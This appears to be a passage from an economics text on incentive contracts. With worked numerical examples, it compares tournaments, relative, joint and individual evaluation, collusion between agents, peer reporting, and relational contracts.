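In the two-outcome example, the agents are risk-neutral but cannot pay fines. Suppose the principal offers a prize W to the agent with the better result and tosses a coin if the results are the same. If both agents work, each wins half the time. If one shirks, he wins outright with probability 0.3 × 0.4 − γ = 0.12 − γ. The two results match with probability 0.46 + 2γ, and he wins half of those ties. His total chance of winning is

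0.12 − γ + 0.23 + γ = 0.35.

The incentive constraint is 0.5W − 1 ≥ 0.35W, so W must be at least 1/0.15 = 6.67. This minimum prize costs the principal 3.33 per agent, compared with 2 under individual evaluation. Correlation changes neither figure. The tournament removes the common shock, but this saves the principal nothing in this model because risk-neutral agents do not need compensation for risk.

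At γ = 0.08, a bonus for succeeding alone would cost only 1.33 per agent. The tournament costs two and a half times as much because it also pays out after ties. Before the coin toss, an agent in a tie expects 3.33. The principal's spending and the incentive it provides break down as follows, using the incentive efficiencies calculated earlier:

| Own result, peer's result | Expected prize | Chance if both work | Expected spending | Incentive provided |
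|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, failure | 6.67 | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Success, success | 3.33 | 0.44 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Failure, failure | 3.33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Failure, success | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.33 | 1.00 |

Almost a quarter of the money rewards joint failure, which is more likely if an agent shirks. That part of the spending weakens the incentive to work, so the rest of the prize has to make up for it. If the principal could keep the prize whenever both agents failed, a prize of 4.76 would be enough, and it would cost 1.81 per agent. That is less than individual evaluation, though still more than the bonus for succeeding alone. (A promise to award the prize whatever happens can have value as a commitment, but that requires a principal whom the agents do not fully trust.)

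If the loser could pay, the same prize gap of 6.67 would cost much less. The principal could pay the winner 4.33 and charge the loser 2.33, for an average cost of 1 per agent, which is the Lazear and Rosen result again.

### When the principal misreads results

Fleckinger and colleagues ask whether poor measurement could justify the always-paid prize. In their version, the principal always recognises the better performer when the results differ, but when both agents fail, she mistakes this for joint success with probability β. A sales manager, for example, might be able to tell which of two salespeople did better, but mistake a week in which both did badly for one in which both did well.

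The mistake makes individual evaluation more expensive because the principal sometimes pays for failure, and because an agent who shirks fails more often and so benefits more from the mistake. At γ = 0.08, the principal records a success with probability 0.6 + 0.24β if the agent works and 0.3 + 0.36β if he shirks. The bonus must therefore be 1/(0.3 − 0.12β). When β rises from 0 to 0.5, the bonus rises from 3.33 to 4.17 and the probability of paying it rises from 0.6 to 0.72, which brings the expected cost to 3.

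The tournament still costs 3.33, because she has only mistaken one kind of tie for another, and a coin settles both.

| Chance of misreading joint failure (β) | Individual, γ = 0 | Individual, γ = 0.08 | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.33 |
| 0.50 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.75 | 3.43 | 3.71 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 4.22 | 4.67 | 3.33 |

The general condition for the tournament to be cheaper is

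β/(1 − β) > (1 − p1)/((1 − p1)² + γ).

In the running example, β has to exceed 0.71 if γ = 0, or 0.625 if γ = 0.08, for the tournament to beat paying for output. Correlation helps the tournament here because it makes joint failure more common, which gives the principal more chances to misread joint failure.

These are very high error rates. Because the principal misreads only ties, the bonus for succeeding alone costs no more than before and beats the tournament at every error rate. A principal who can only tell which agent did better can also offer this bonus, if she can recognise a tie and withhold the prize. Bad measurement can therefore make relative evaluation better than individual evaluation, but in this model it is not a reason to award the prize every time.

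### Unequal contestants

The contestants so far have been equally able. When one is stronger, near ties are rarer, so extra effort is less likely to change who wins. Suppose one of Lazear and Rosen's workers has an advantage that adds d to his output, and the prize gap stays at 3.54. Both workers then choose an effort of e^(−d²/4), which is 1 if they are equal, 0.78 if d = 1 and 0.37 if d = 2. When d = 2, the stronger worker wins 92% of the time, so neither worker gains much from extra effort.

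A mismatch in ability also weakens the bonus for succeeding alone. If a colleague succeeds 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, the principal would have to pay 16.67 instead of the usual 8.33. Fleckinger and colleagues therefore recommend larger bonuses for weaker agents under relative evaluation and for stronger agents under joint evaluation, where an able colleague makes success more rewarding.

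A *handicap*, as in golf, gives the weaker contestant a head start. Lazear and Rosen find that the head start that firms offer in a competitive labour market is only about half the difference in efficient output. Suppose that effort costs the stronger worker μ²/2 and the weaker one μ², so their efficient efforts are 1 and 0.5. Contests among equals would pay them 1 and 0.5 on average. In a mixed contest, the firm can adjust the prize gap so that both make the efficient effort under any handicap, but the handicap changes how they share the purse of 1.5:

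| Head start for the weaker worker | Prize gap | Stronger worker's chance of winning | Stronger worker's expected pay | Weaker worker's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | 64% | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 3.60 | 57% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 3.54 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both workers are willing to stay in the contest only if the weaker one gets a head start of about 0.25. With no head start, the weaker worker would do better in a contest against his equals, and with a full one, the stronger worker would leave.

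To set a handicap, firms need to know which workers are stronger. Lazear and Rosen show that if only the workers know, weaker workers try to enter the contests meant for stronger ones. In the example, a weaker worker who keeps his effort at 0.5 expects 0.51 in the stronger workers' contest and 0.50 in his own. The difference grows with the gap in ability. Mixed contests without handicaps generally lead one type to work too much and the other too little, so firms have a reason to screen applicants by their credentials or past results. A piece rate avoids the problem because a worker's pay doesn't depend on whom he works with. *Economic Contests*, however, concludes that a principal who can choose both the prize gap and how precisely to monitor can manage this kind of entry in a tournament.

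### Did Tiger Woods make other golfers play worse?

To test whether a much stronger rival discourages effort, Jennifer Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport in the early 2000s. The abstract of her working paper, quoted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, reports that more skilled golfers took 0.8 more strokes per tournament when Woods played. Less skilled golfers, who had little chance of a top prize anyway, played no worse. The effect was larger when Woods was winning and disappeared during his slumps. Brown published the study in 2011 using scores from 1999 to 2010, and PsyPost's *Tiger Woods superstar status hobbled the competition* puts the effect in that version at nearly a full stroke.

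The pattern fits the theory, but later work described in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) has cast doubt on it. Jonathan Guryan, Kory Kroft and Matthew Notowidigdo used the tour's nearly random pairings and found no sign that golfers did worse when they played alongside Woods. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman found that Brown's result did not hold when they added missing tournaments, changed the sample, or corrected statistically for conditions that affected everyone in the same tournament.

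Babington and colleagues repeated the study and extended it to three other stars, the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. They chose golf and skiing because competitors perform one at a time and judges do not decide the scores. Their estimates for men's golf were close to Brown's, but they could not rule out that Woods had no effect on highly ranked golfers. They also found little robust evidence of an effect for the other three stars, though there was weak evidence that lower-ranked skiers did better against Vonn.

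These results leave the size of the effect uncertain, and it may be small in professional sport. Golf tournaments pay many prizes, so a player who cannot beat the star can still compete for second place. Babington and colleagues cite a model by Stefan Szymanski and Tommaso Valletti in which a larger second prize restores the effort of weaker contestants for this reason. When two salespeople compete for a single bonus, the weaker one has no second prize to aim for.

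### How to divide the prize money

With more than two contestants, the principal also has to decide how to divide the money. If agents are risk-neutral and losers can pay, she has a lot of freedom. Lazear and Rosen note that in a contest among N workers, N − 2 of the prizes can take any value. The division matters more if agents are risk-averse, or if the principal has a fixed budget and cannot charge the losers.

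Nalebuff and Stiglitz show that giving everything to the winner can fail in a large group, because each agent has so small a chance of winning that he loses little by doing nothing. They find that a penalty for finishing last works better. Few agents incur it, but an agent who stops working becomes much more likely to. They add that, in practice, losers are often less able as well as unlucky, and may stop trying if they keep losing.

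A contest with several rounds needs a large top prize to motivate the finalists. In *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, Rosen observes that winning an early round brings the chance to compete for later prizes, while a finalist has no later round to reach. Suppose that four of Lazear and Rosen's workers play two rounds, and that winning must be worth 3.54 in each round to induce an effort of 1. In the final, the winner must receive 3.54 more than the runner-up. A first-round winner is sure of at least the runner-up's prize and has an even chance of receiving 3.54 more. That chance is worth 1.77, or 1.27 after subtracting the 0.5 cost of his effort in the final. The runner-up's prize therefore has to exceed the first-round losers' pay by only 3.54 − 1.27 = 2.27. Each additional early round would add another gap of 2.27 between prizes, but the gap in the final would still be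 3.54.

In a single round, the best way to divide the prize money depends on where in the ranking near ties occur. An agent gains from overtaking a rival only if the two places carry different prizes, so a principal who knows the distribution of luck can put the difference where extra effort is most likely to change the ranking. Mikhail Drugov and Dmitry Ryvkin showed in 2020 that, for risk-neutral agents, this generally means giving equal prizes to a certain number of top performers and nothing to anyone else. That number depends on the shape of the distribution.

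A principal who misjudges how luck is distributed may put the prize differences between the wrong ranks. If she gives everything to first place and the winner usually finishes far ahead, few agents can change the result by working harder. *Robust Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2026) assumes that the principal knows only an upper limit on the Shannon entropy of luck, a measure of how widely it is spread. It looks for the division of the prize money that produces the most effort under the worst distribution within that limit. Without a limit, luck could be so widely spread that no prizes would induce much effort.

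| Agents | Share of the purse, from first place to last | Most effort that winner-take-all could lose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91, 0.09, 0 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10, 0 | 35.5% |
| 10 | 0.43, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.07, 0.05, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 98.9% |

The last column compares winner-take-all with the robust prizes when effort costs are quadratic. Winner-take-all does almost as well with three agents, but with ten it could lose nearly all the effort that the robust prizes guarantee.

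Every robust division pays first place more than any other rank and pays everyone except the last agent. The prizes spread incentives across the ranking, so no single distribution of luck can remove most of them. The prizes are still very unequal because a step up in pay at a high rank goes to few agents, while one at a low rank goes to nearly all of them. The principal therefore has to make the steps at the top much larger to spend the same amount on each.

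In a very large tournament, an agent who outperforms a fraction z of the others should receive −log(1 − z) times the average prize. The median agent receives 0.69 times the average, an agent at the 90th percentile 2.3 times, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6 times. The Gini coefficient of these prizes is 0.5, on a scale from 0 for equal prizes to almost 1 when one agent in a large group takes everything. For large groups, Drugov and Ryvkin suggest an approximation that divides the purse into n − 1 equal parts for n agents. The winner gets the first part, the top two split the second, the top three split the third, and so on. The rule is less accurate in small groups, and with four agents it gives the winner 61% of the purse instead of 80%.

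Drugov and Ryvkin assume identical, risk-neutral agents and take the tournament as given. Their robust division of prizes protects the principal against a mistaken belief about luck. But it gives the largest prize to first place, and a star among the contestants could weaken the incentive to compete for it.

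## Can agents defeat relative pay by agreeing not to compete?

Relative evaluation saves the principal money only if the agents compete, but they can earn more if both shirk, because each one's work lowers the other's chance of succeeding alone. With the bonus of 8.33 at γ = 0.08, each agent earns 0.33 if both work and 1.08 if both shirk.

A bare promise to shirk would not hold, because either agent could gain 0.75 by secretly working. The agents need a *side contract*, an agreement they make without the principal to share pay or coordinate effort.

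### Sharing the winner's bonus

Fleckinger and colleagues describe a side contract that works even if the agents cannot see each other's effort. An agent who succeeds alone pays part of his bonus, t, to the colleague who failed.

Suppose the colleague works. If an agent shirks, his chance of succeeding alone, and so having to pay t, falls from 0.16 to 0.04. His chance of failing alone, and so receiving t, rises from 0.16 to 0.34. The agreement therefore raises his expected gain from shirking by 0.12t + 0.18t = 0.30t. Since he was indifferent between working and shirking without the agreement, any positive t makes him prefer to shirk.

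If t is small, one of the two agents will still work, because working while the colleague shirks adds 0.75 − 0.30t to an agent's payoff. Once t reaches 2.5, neither gains by working. An agreement to split the bonus equally sets t at 4.17, so neither agent works and the principal still pays each of them 1.08 on average.

This assumes that the winner pays as agreed. Glover quotes Jean Tirole's remark that side contracts are harder to enforce than ordinary ones, partly because organisations routinely forbid side contracts. Economists often treat an enforceable side contract as shorthand for trust between people who expect to keep working together.

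### What it costs to prevent collusion

The principal can raise the bonus until the agents prefer working together to shirking together. Each succeeds alone with probability 0.16 if both work and 0.13 if both shirk, so the bonus w must satisfy

0.16w − 1 ≥ 0.13w, or w ≥ 33.3.

In general, the smallest such bonus is c/((1 − p1 − p0)(p1 − p0)). The principal's expected payment per agent rises from 1.33 to 5.33. Individual evaluation costs 2 per agent and gives the agents no reason to collude, because neither one's effort affects the other's pay.

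The bonus has to be this large because working barely changes how often exactly one agent succeeds. Mixed results are most common when each agent has a 50% chance of success, and 0.6 and 0.3 are both fairly close to that. The formula holds only when p1 + p0 < 1. If p0 were 0.4, a pair who worked and a pair who shirked would produce mixed results equally often, so no bonus for succeeding alone could make them prefer working. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, shirkers would produce more mixed results than workers, and a larger bonus would make collusion more attractive.

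Even a bonus of 33.3 rules out only joint shirking. If one agent works and the other shirks, exactly one of them succeeds with probability 0.38, and the pair nets 0.38 × 33.3 − 1 = 11.67, compared with 8.67 if both work. They can make the one-worker arrangement stable by agreeing to split the bonus equally. The worker then expects 5.33 and the shirker 6.33, and neither gains by changing his effort. No bonus for succeeding alone can remove this temptation unless p1 is below one half.

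Glover and Xue (2014), in *Relational Contracts as a Foundation for Bonus Pools*, study agents who repeatedly work alongside each other. They find that under relative evaluation, the agents prefer to take turns working, and that a contract that prevents this also prevents them from shirking together.

The principal could also pay something for joint success. At γ = 0.08, however, the cheapest contract under which the pair gains nothing from either kind of collusion is individual evaluation, which pays 3.33 for success regardless of the colleague's result.

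Joint evaluation does not have this weakness. At γ = −0.08, the agents earn most when both work, so they have no reason to agree on anything else.

### Agents who insure each other

Risk-averse agents may share bonuses without intending to shirk. The best contract for the risk-averse agents described earlier, at γ = 0.08, pays 3.90 to an agent who succeeds alone and charges 1.24 to one who fails alone. If the agents agree to split the total equally, each receives 1.33 when only one succeeds. Working then adds only 0.31 to an agent's expected satisfaction, less than the effort cost of 1, so both shirk.

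*Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) shows that such insurance never helps the principal if the agents see only what she sees. The agents undo her incentives if she ignores it, and if she anticipates it, she can offer only contracts that leave them nothing to insure. When the agents are identical, this means she must pay both the same if one succeeds and the other fails. It is as if she saw only the total number of successes, so she cannot use relative evaluation.

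### When cooperation helps the principal

Agreements between the agents become useful to the principal if the agents can see each other's effort and bind each other to it. They then choose their efforts jointly to maximise their combined earnings.

Suppose that the projects are independent and the principal pays only for joint success. If the pair shirks, the chance of joint success falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Working costs them 2 in total, so the smallest sufficient bonus for the pair is

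2/(0.36 − 0.09) = 7.41, or 3.70 each.

The principal's expected payment per agent is 0.36 × 3.70 = 1.33, compared with 2 under any scheme when the agents decide separately.

An agent who thought only of himself would shirk at this bonus. If his colleague works, his own work raises the chance of joint success by 0.18, which is worth 0.67 to him, less than his effort cost of 1. But it is worth 1.33 to the pair, so they agree that he should work. The principal takes their ability to cooperate into account when she sets the bonus, so each agent earns a rent of 0.33 instead of 1.

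Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1990), Hal Varian (1990), Ram Ramakrishnan and Anjan Thakor (1991) and Hideshi Itoh (1993) established similar results for risk-averse agents. *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh 1991) summarises their common findings. Side contracts never help the principal if the agents' efforts are hidden from each other. If the agents can see each other's effort and their projects are technologically independent, side contracts help her as long as the correlation between results is below some positive threshold.

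With risk-averse agents, the saving comes from spreading risk. Suppose each agent receives 40% of his own output. If the agents coordinate their efforts, the principal can instead give each agent 20% of both outputs. The pair still receives 40% of whatever either agent adds, so they choose the same efforts. If their luck is independent, the variance of each agent's pay is halved, and the principal has less risk to compensate them for. When the agents share more luck, spreading removes less risk and relative evaluation would remove more, which is why there is a threshold. Itoh's *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (1993) proves, under certain assumptions, that the principal can obtain any pair of efforts more cheaply when agents can make such agreements.

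Varian's example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to small groups whose members guaranteed one another's loans. If one member fell behind, the others risked losing their own credit, so they had a reason to watch him and the means to pressure him. Varian cites a recovery rate of 98%, compared with 30 to 40% for conventional lenders in the country. Monitoring may explain only part of the difference, because members also chose whom to join and helped each other through bad times.

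### Cooperation without binding agreements

Colleagues can rarely take each other to court for shirking. Che and Yoo showed in 2001 that colleagues may not need to if they work together indefinitely and see each other's effort. Each agent works until either one shirks, and both shirk from then on.

Fleckinger and colleagues derive the cost of this arrangement when the agents' results are correlated. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. The principal commits to paying each agent B for joint success in every period. While both work, an agent expects (p1² + γ)B − c per period. If he shirks, he expects (p0p1 + γ)B now and (p0² + γ)B in every later period. In a weighted average over all periods, the present counts for 1 − δ and the future for δ, so the agent works if

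(p1² + γ)B − c ≥ (1 − δ)(p0p1 + γ)B + δ(p0² + γ)B.

Again γ cancels out, and the smallest sufficient bonus is

B = c/((p1 − p0)(p1 + δp0)).

With δ = 0.9, the bonus is 3.83, down from 5.56 when the agents meet only once. At γ = 0.04, an agent who shirks gains 0.31 immediately but loses about 0.034 in every later period. Future periods together count nine times as much as the present one, so the total loss equals the gain. The threat is credible because an agent who expects his colleague to shirk would raise his expected pay by only 0.34 if he worked, and his effort would cost him 1.

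Repeated interaction does not make relative evaluation any cheaper for the principal. If a colleague punished an agent's shirking by shirking too, the agent would be more likely to succeed alone and earn the bonus. The harshest punishment available is for the colleague to keep working, which he does anyway. The bonus for succeeding alone therefore stays at 8.33.

Joint evaluation is the cheaper scheme when

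(p1² + γ)/((p1 − p0)(p1 + δp0)) ≤ (p1(1 − p1) − γ)/((1 − p1)(p1 − p0)),

which simplifies to

γ ≤ [δp0/(1 + δp0)] × p1(1 − p1).

For δ = 0.9, the limit is (0.27/1.27) × 0.24 = 0.051.

| Scheme | Bonus | Expected pay, γ = 0.04 | Expected pay, γ = 0.08 | Joint pay is cheaper up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, δ = 0 | 5.56 | 2.22 | 2.44 | γ = 0 |
| Joint, δ = 0.5 | 4.44 | 1.78 | 1.96 | γ = 0.031 |
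| Joint, δ = 0.9 | 3.83 | 1.53 | 1.69 | γ = 0.051 |
| Joint, δ close to 1 | 3.70 | 1.48 | 1.63 | γ = 0.055 |
| Relative, no collusion | 8.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 | |

At δ = 0.9, joint evaluation costs the principal 1.53 when γ is 0.04, compared with 1.67 for relative evaluation, but relative evaluation still costs less when γ is 0.08. As δ approaches 1, the joint bonus approaches 3.70, the bonus the principal would pay if the agents could make binding agreements with each other.

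The last row applies only if agents under relative evaluation do not collude, which is doubtful when they can watch each other indefinitely. At γ = 0.08, they can agree that both will shirk, and that if either breaks the agreement, both will work from then on. An agent who breaks it gains 0.75 once and then loses 0.75 in every later period, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 0.5. Fruit pickers in a study by Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul seem to have held back in a similar way. The principal can count on 1.33 only if the agents cannot see each other's effort or have some other reason not to collude. If they can collude, joint evaluation at 1.69 is better than individual evaluation at 2.

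Agents can cooperate in as few as two periods. Arya, Fellingham and Glover showed in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (1997) that pay based on both managers' results gives each manager a reason to monitor the other and a way to punish him.

Suppose that two agents with independent projects work together for two periods and care equally about both. In the second period, the principal pays each agent 5.56 if both projects succeed. Both working and both shirking are then equilibria, worth 1 and 0.5 to each agent. The agents can therefore punish shirking in the first period by both shirking in the second, which lowers the shirker's payoff by 0.5. With this threat, a first-period bonus of 3.70 is enough to motivate work, and the principal's expected payment per agent in that period falls from 2 to 1.33. Her expected payment in the second period is still 2 per agent, because there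 is no later period for punishment.

These punishments hurt the agent who imposes them as much as the one who shirked, so both would gain by forgiving the offence. If the agents expect forgiveness, the threat fails and the principal has to pay more.

There is some evidence that informal cooperation matters among senior managers. Glover describes a 2012 study in which Li compared several models of top executives' pay, judging each by the consistency of its estimates of the executives' risk aversion. A model of informal group incentives did best, and a model in which executives write explicit side contracts did worse than one of purely individual incentives.

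All this also assumes that the principal keeps her promises. Kvaløy and Olsen (2005) find that if she keeps them only to protect future dealings, a collusion-proof form of relative evaluation can be best when effort is very productive.

### Asking the agents about each other

If the agents know who worked, the principal can ask them. Ma (1988), in *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents*, proved that the principal can then reach the ideal outcome, in which she pays only the cost of effort.

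A simple scheme for two independent projects shows how. After the agents choose their efforts but before the results are known, each tells the principal whether his colleague worked. An agent receives nothing if his colleague reports him for shirking. Otherwise, he receives 1.67 if he reported that his colleague worked and the colleague succeeded, or that his colleague shirked and the colleague failed.

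| | Expected pay for reporting "worked" | Expected pay for reporting "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague worked | 0.6 × 1.67 = 1.00 | 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67 |
| Colleague shirked | 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.50 | 0.7 × 1.67 = 1.17 |

Telling the truth pays better in both rows, so an agent who works expects 1, which just covers his effort, and one who shirks expects 0. The principal gets the work for 1 per agent, even though she cannot fine anyone. She cannot infer an agent's effort from his colleague's result, but she can use that result to check what the agent said about the colleague.

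A scheme like this may have other equilibria, including bad ones. Ma's multi-stage mechanism makes the ideal outcome the only equilibrium. Glover objects that such mechanisms are often too complicated to explain real institutions. Some let agents choose from infinitely many messages when there are only two possible facts to report.

Collusion is a more serious difficulty. In the example, the agents can agree to shirk and vouch for each other. Each then expects 0.5 for no effort, instead of a net payoff of zero for working. But either agent could get 1.17 by telling the truth, leaving his colleague with nothing, so both need a reason to keep the agreement. Fleckinger and colleagues note that Sandro Brusco pointed out in 1997 that side payments could provide one. They also cite Kristy Towry's suggestion that fear of collusion may explain why firms are reluctant to base pay on peer evaluations.

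If the agents can make binding agreements with each other, they can coordinate their reports as easily as their efforts. Itoh concludes that no reporting scheme can then improve on the best contract for agents who cooperate. With independent projects, the principal therefore pays 1 per agent if the agents report honestly and 1.33 if they act as a pair. Both are less than the 2 she would pay if the agents knew nothing about each other's effort.

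### Apart or together?

The principal can often influence whether her agents are able to cooperate. Itoh gives the example of two managers competing for a promotion, whom a firm could assign to offices in California and Massachusetts. Fleckinger and colleagues compare keeping agents apart under relative evaluation with letting them work together under joint evaluation, assuming that agents who work together can bind each other:

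| Arrangement | Expected pay, γ = 0 | Expected pay, γ = 0.04 | Expected pay, γ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart, relative evaluation | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Together, joint evaluation | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| Either, individual evaluation | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Working together is cheaper up to γ = 0.055. Ramakrishnan and Thakor argued in 1991 that the possibility of agents working together favours joint evaluation, since a small positive correlation is no longer enough to justify competition.

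The layout of the work may determine which scheme is better. Itoh notes that large stocks of half-finished goods between work stations let factory workers work alone. When a manufacturer cuts these stocks, as in Japanese just-in-time production, workers at neighbouring stations have to deal with each other constantly. They can then help, hinder and watch one another more easily, which favours joint evaluation. Itoh suggests this may be one reason team-based work spread along with just-in-time production, but calls the argument speculative.

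A principal who misjudges whether her agents will cooperate can end up paying them even though they shirk. At γ = 0.08, if she uses relative evaluation for salespeople who secretly agree to split the bonus, both shirk and she pays each of them 1.08 on average. If she offers 3.70 for joint success to salespeople who do not trust each other, both shirk again and she pays each of them 0.63. Individual evaluation costs her more than either scheme does when that scheme induces effort, but a bonus slightly above 3.33 gets both to work whether or not they cooperate.

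## What if the principal's promises, ratings or funds are limited?

Individual evaluation gets both agents to work whether or not they cooperate, but only if they believe the principal will pay what she owes. They may have reason to doubt this if she is the only judge of their work, if no court can enforce her promise, or if she might not have the money.

### When only the principal can judge the work

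A court can check a sales figure, but not a manager's opinion of how well a lawyer handled a client. Suppose the principal alone decides whether each project succeeded. Under individual evaluation, every success she admits costs her 3.33, so once the work is done she gains by calling every project a failure. The agents foresee this and shirk. Fleckinger and colleagues mention that law firms often manipulate discretionary bonuses.

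James Malcomson proposed a remedy in the 1980s: fix the total payment in advance. If the principal must always award the tournament prize of 6.67 to one of the two agents, a bad rating saves her nothing, and a court only has to check that she paid. This prize looked wasteful earlier, at 3.33 per agent, but if she could keep the money after a joint failure, she would always report one. (A fixed purse doesn't stop her from favouring a friend, since the choice of winner costs her nothing either way.)

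With a single agent, no one else can receive the money withheld from him. W. Bentley MacLeod showed in 2003 that the principal can make her ratings credible by destroying that money. In the running example, she sets aside 3.33, gives it to the agent if he succeeds and burns it if he fails. This costs her 3.33 every time, instead of 2 on average.

Madhav Rajan and Stefan Reichelstein pointed out in 2006 that with two agents, the principal can give the money one of them forfeits to a successful colleague. Suppose she sets aside a purse of 4.76. An agent who succeeds alone gets all of it, two who succeed get 2.38 each, and if both fail she gives it to charity. If the colleague works, success is worth 0.4 × 4.76 + 0.6 × 2.38 = 3.33 to an agent, just enough to motivate him. The purse costs her 2.38 per agent. This is relative evaluation, even though the projects are independent and the colleague's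 result gives no information about the agent's effort.

A related problem arises if a court can check an agent's own result but not his colleague's. If an agent's bonus shrank whenever his colleague succeeded, the principal would always claim that the colleague had succeeded. Fleckinger and colleagues observe that individual pay and tournaments both prevent this. Individual pay doesn't depend on her claims about the colleague, and a tournament fixes the total she pays.

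### Promises that rest on future dealings

Sometimes everyone can see the results, but nobody can prove them in court. The principal may still pay because the agents would otherwise stop working for her. Economists call an agreement that rests on this threat a *relational contract*.

Suppose that a success is worth 10 more to the principal than a failure, and that if she ever breaks her word, the agents shirk from then on and she pays them nothing. Two working agents add 2 × 0.3 × 10 = 6 to her expected earnings each period and cost her 4, so the relationship is worth 2 per period. If she gives the next period a weight of δ relative to the present one, she keeps her promise as long as

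largest total bonus she may owe ≤ 2 × δ/(1 − δ).

Under individual evaluation, the principal owes 6.67 when both agents succeed. At δ = 0.75 her future gains are worth only 6, so the agents know she would break her promise.

She can solve this by promising 4.76 to an agent who succeeds alone and 2.38 to each if both succeed. These are the payments from the shared purse, except that she now keeps the money if both fail. Each agent's incentive and expected pay (0.24 × 4.76 + 0.36 × 2.38 = 2) are the same as under individual evaluation. But she never owes more than 4.76 in total, which is less than the 6 she would lose by cheating. The smallest δ at which the agents can trust her falls from 0.77 to 0.70.

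The agents have to react together for this to work. Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, compares workers who respond only to their own treatment with workers who all withdraw their effort if the firm cheats any of them. In the first case, a principal who cheats one agent loses only his half of the relationship. That half is worth 3 at δ = 0.75, which is too little to support an individual bonus of 3.33. In the second case, she loses 6 whichever agent she cheats. This is more than enough to support individual bonuses when one agent succeeds and she owes 3.33, but not when both succeed and she owes 6.67. Under the linked scheme, she owes the same total whether one agent succeeds or both do.

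Levin proves a general version for any number of workers whose measured performance can take many values. If all the workers would retaliate when the firm breaks its promise to any one of them, the best contract pays a fixed prize to at most one worker, even if their luck is unconnected and they don't mind risk. This collective threat limits only the firm's total pay, so the firm does best to offer the whole amount to the worker whose performance is the strongest evidence of effort. If workers respond only to their own treatment, relative evaluation loses this advantage.

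A collective threat also lets the profit from one agent make the principal's promise to a less profitable agent credible. Suppose a success is worth 14 from the first agent and 8 from the second. Under individual evaluation, the principal earns 2.2 per period from the first and 0.4 from the second. At δ = 0.75, those future profits are worth 6.6 and 1.2, so the second agent on his own could not trust her to pay his bonus of 3.33. The combined value of 7.8 is enough to cover both bonuses.

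The drawback is that workers may mistake a necessary change for a broken promise. Hewlett-Packard and IBM had long reputations for job security, and both faced widespread discontent when they laid off workers in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In Levin's model, a firm that expects to shrink may do better by making separate promises to the workers it will keep and those it may have to dismiss. His example is Microsoft, whose long-serving temporary workers wore orange badges instead of blue ones and could not join company social clubs. A manager at a firm that supplied some of these workers said such rules prevented a sense of broken trust when an assignment ended.

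In this model, strong unions can help workers respond together, but if they also win workers a larger share of future gains, the firm has less to lose by cheating. A worker's share of those gains gives him a reason to perform, but it cannot make the firm's promise to his colleague more credible.

### When effort is more productive

In Levin's model, workers do not watch or punish one another. *Team Incentives in Relational Employment Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2005) allows for both. As in the earlier analysis of repeated play, agents who see each other's effort will work for a smaller joint bonus, but the principal still owes two of these bonuses at once.

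At δ = 0.75, a joint bonus of 4.04 per agent is enough. It costs the principal 1.45 per agent on average, so the relationship is worth 3.09 to her per period, or 9.27 in future gains. That covers the 8.08 she owes when both agents succeed. At δ = 0.71, the agents need 4.10 each, and the total of 8.20 exceeds her future gains of 7.46. She can no longer credibly promise joint pay, but she can still promise the linked scheme, which pays out at most 4.76.

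Kvaløy and Olsen illustrate their results with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, as in the running example. Their formulas give the following ranges of δ if agents do not collude:

| How much more a success is worth | No credible scheme | Relative evaluation best | Mixture that favours joint success best | Pay only for joint success best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Below 0.80 | Never | Never | 0.80 and above |
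| 10 | Below 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.73 | Never | 0.73 and above |
| 15 | Below 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.59 and above |
| 20 | Below 0.37 | 0.37 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.50 and above |

When effort is not very productive, the principal loses little by breaking promises about pay, so only very patient parties can sustain any scheme. Patient agents also discipline each other well, which makes joint pay best. When effort is more productive, less patient parties can also sustain a scheme, and some of them do best with relative evaluation. Kvaløy and Olsen therefore expect relative evaluation, and mixtures close to individual pay, to be more common where effort is more productive.

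That prediction assumes that relationships differ widely in patience. For a fixed δ of 0.6, the pattern reverses. The principal pays only for joint success if a success is worth at least 14.6, and uses relative evaluation if it is worth between 12.0 and 14.1. In the table, the range for relative evaluation also stops widening after a value of 15, and from there the range for mixtures grows instead.

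The risk of collusion limits which linked schemes the principal can use. Under the linked scheme, agents who toss a coin each period to decide which of them works would earn 1.21 each on average, compared with 1 if both worked. To prevent this, the principal must move payments closer to individual evaluation, which raises the most she may owe. If a success is worth 20 and δ is 0.42, she cannot credibly promise the payments for individual evaluation, but she can credibly promise about 5.27 to an agent who succeeds alone and 2.72 to each agent if both succeed. These payments prevent collusion but raise her expected payment to each agent from 2 to 2.24.

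### Why a firm might choose not to measure individuals

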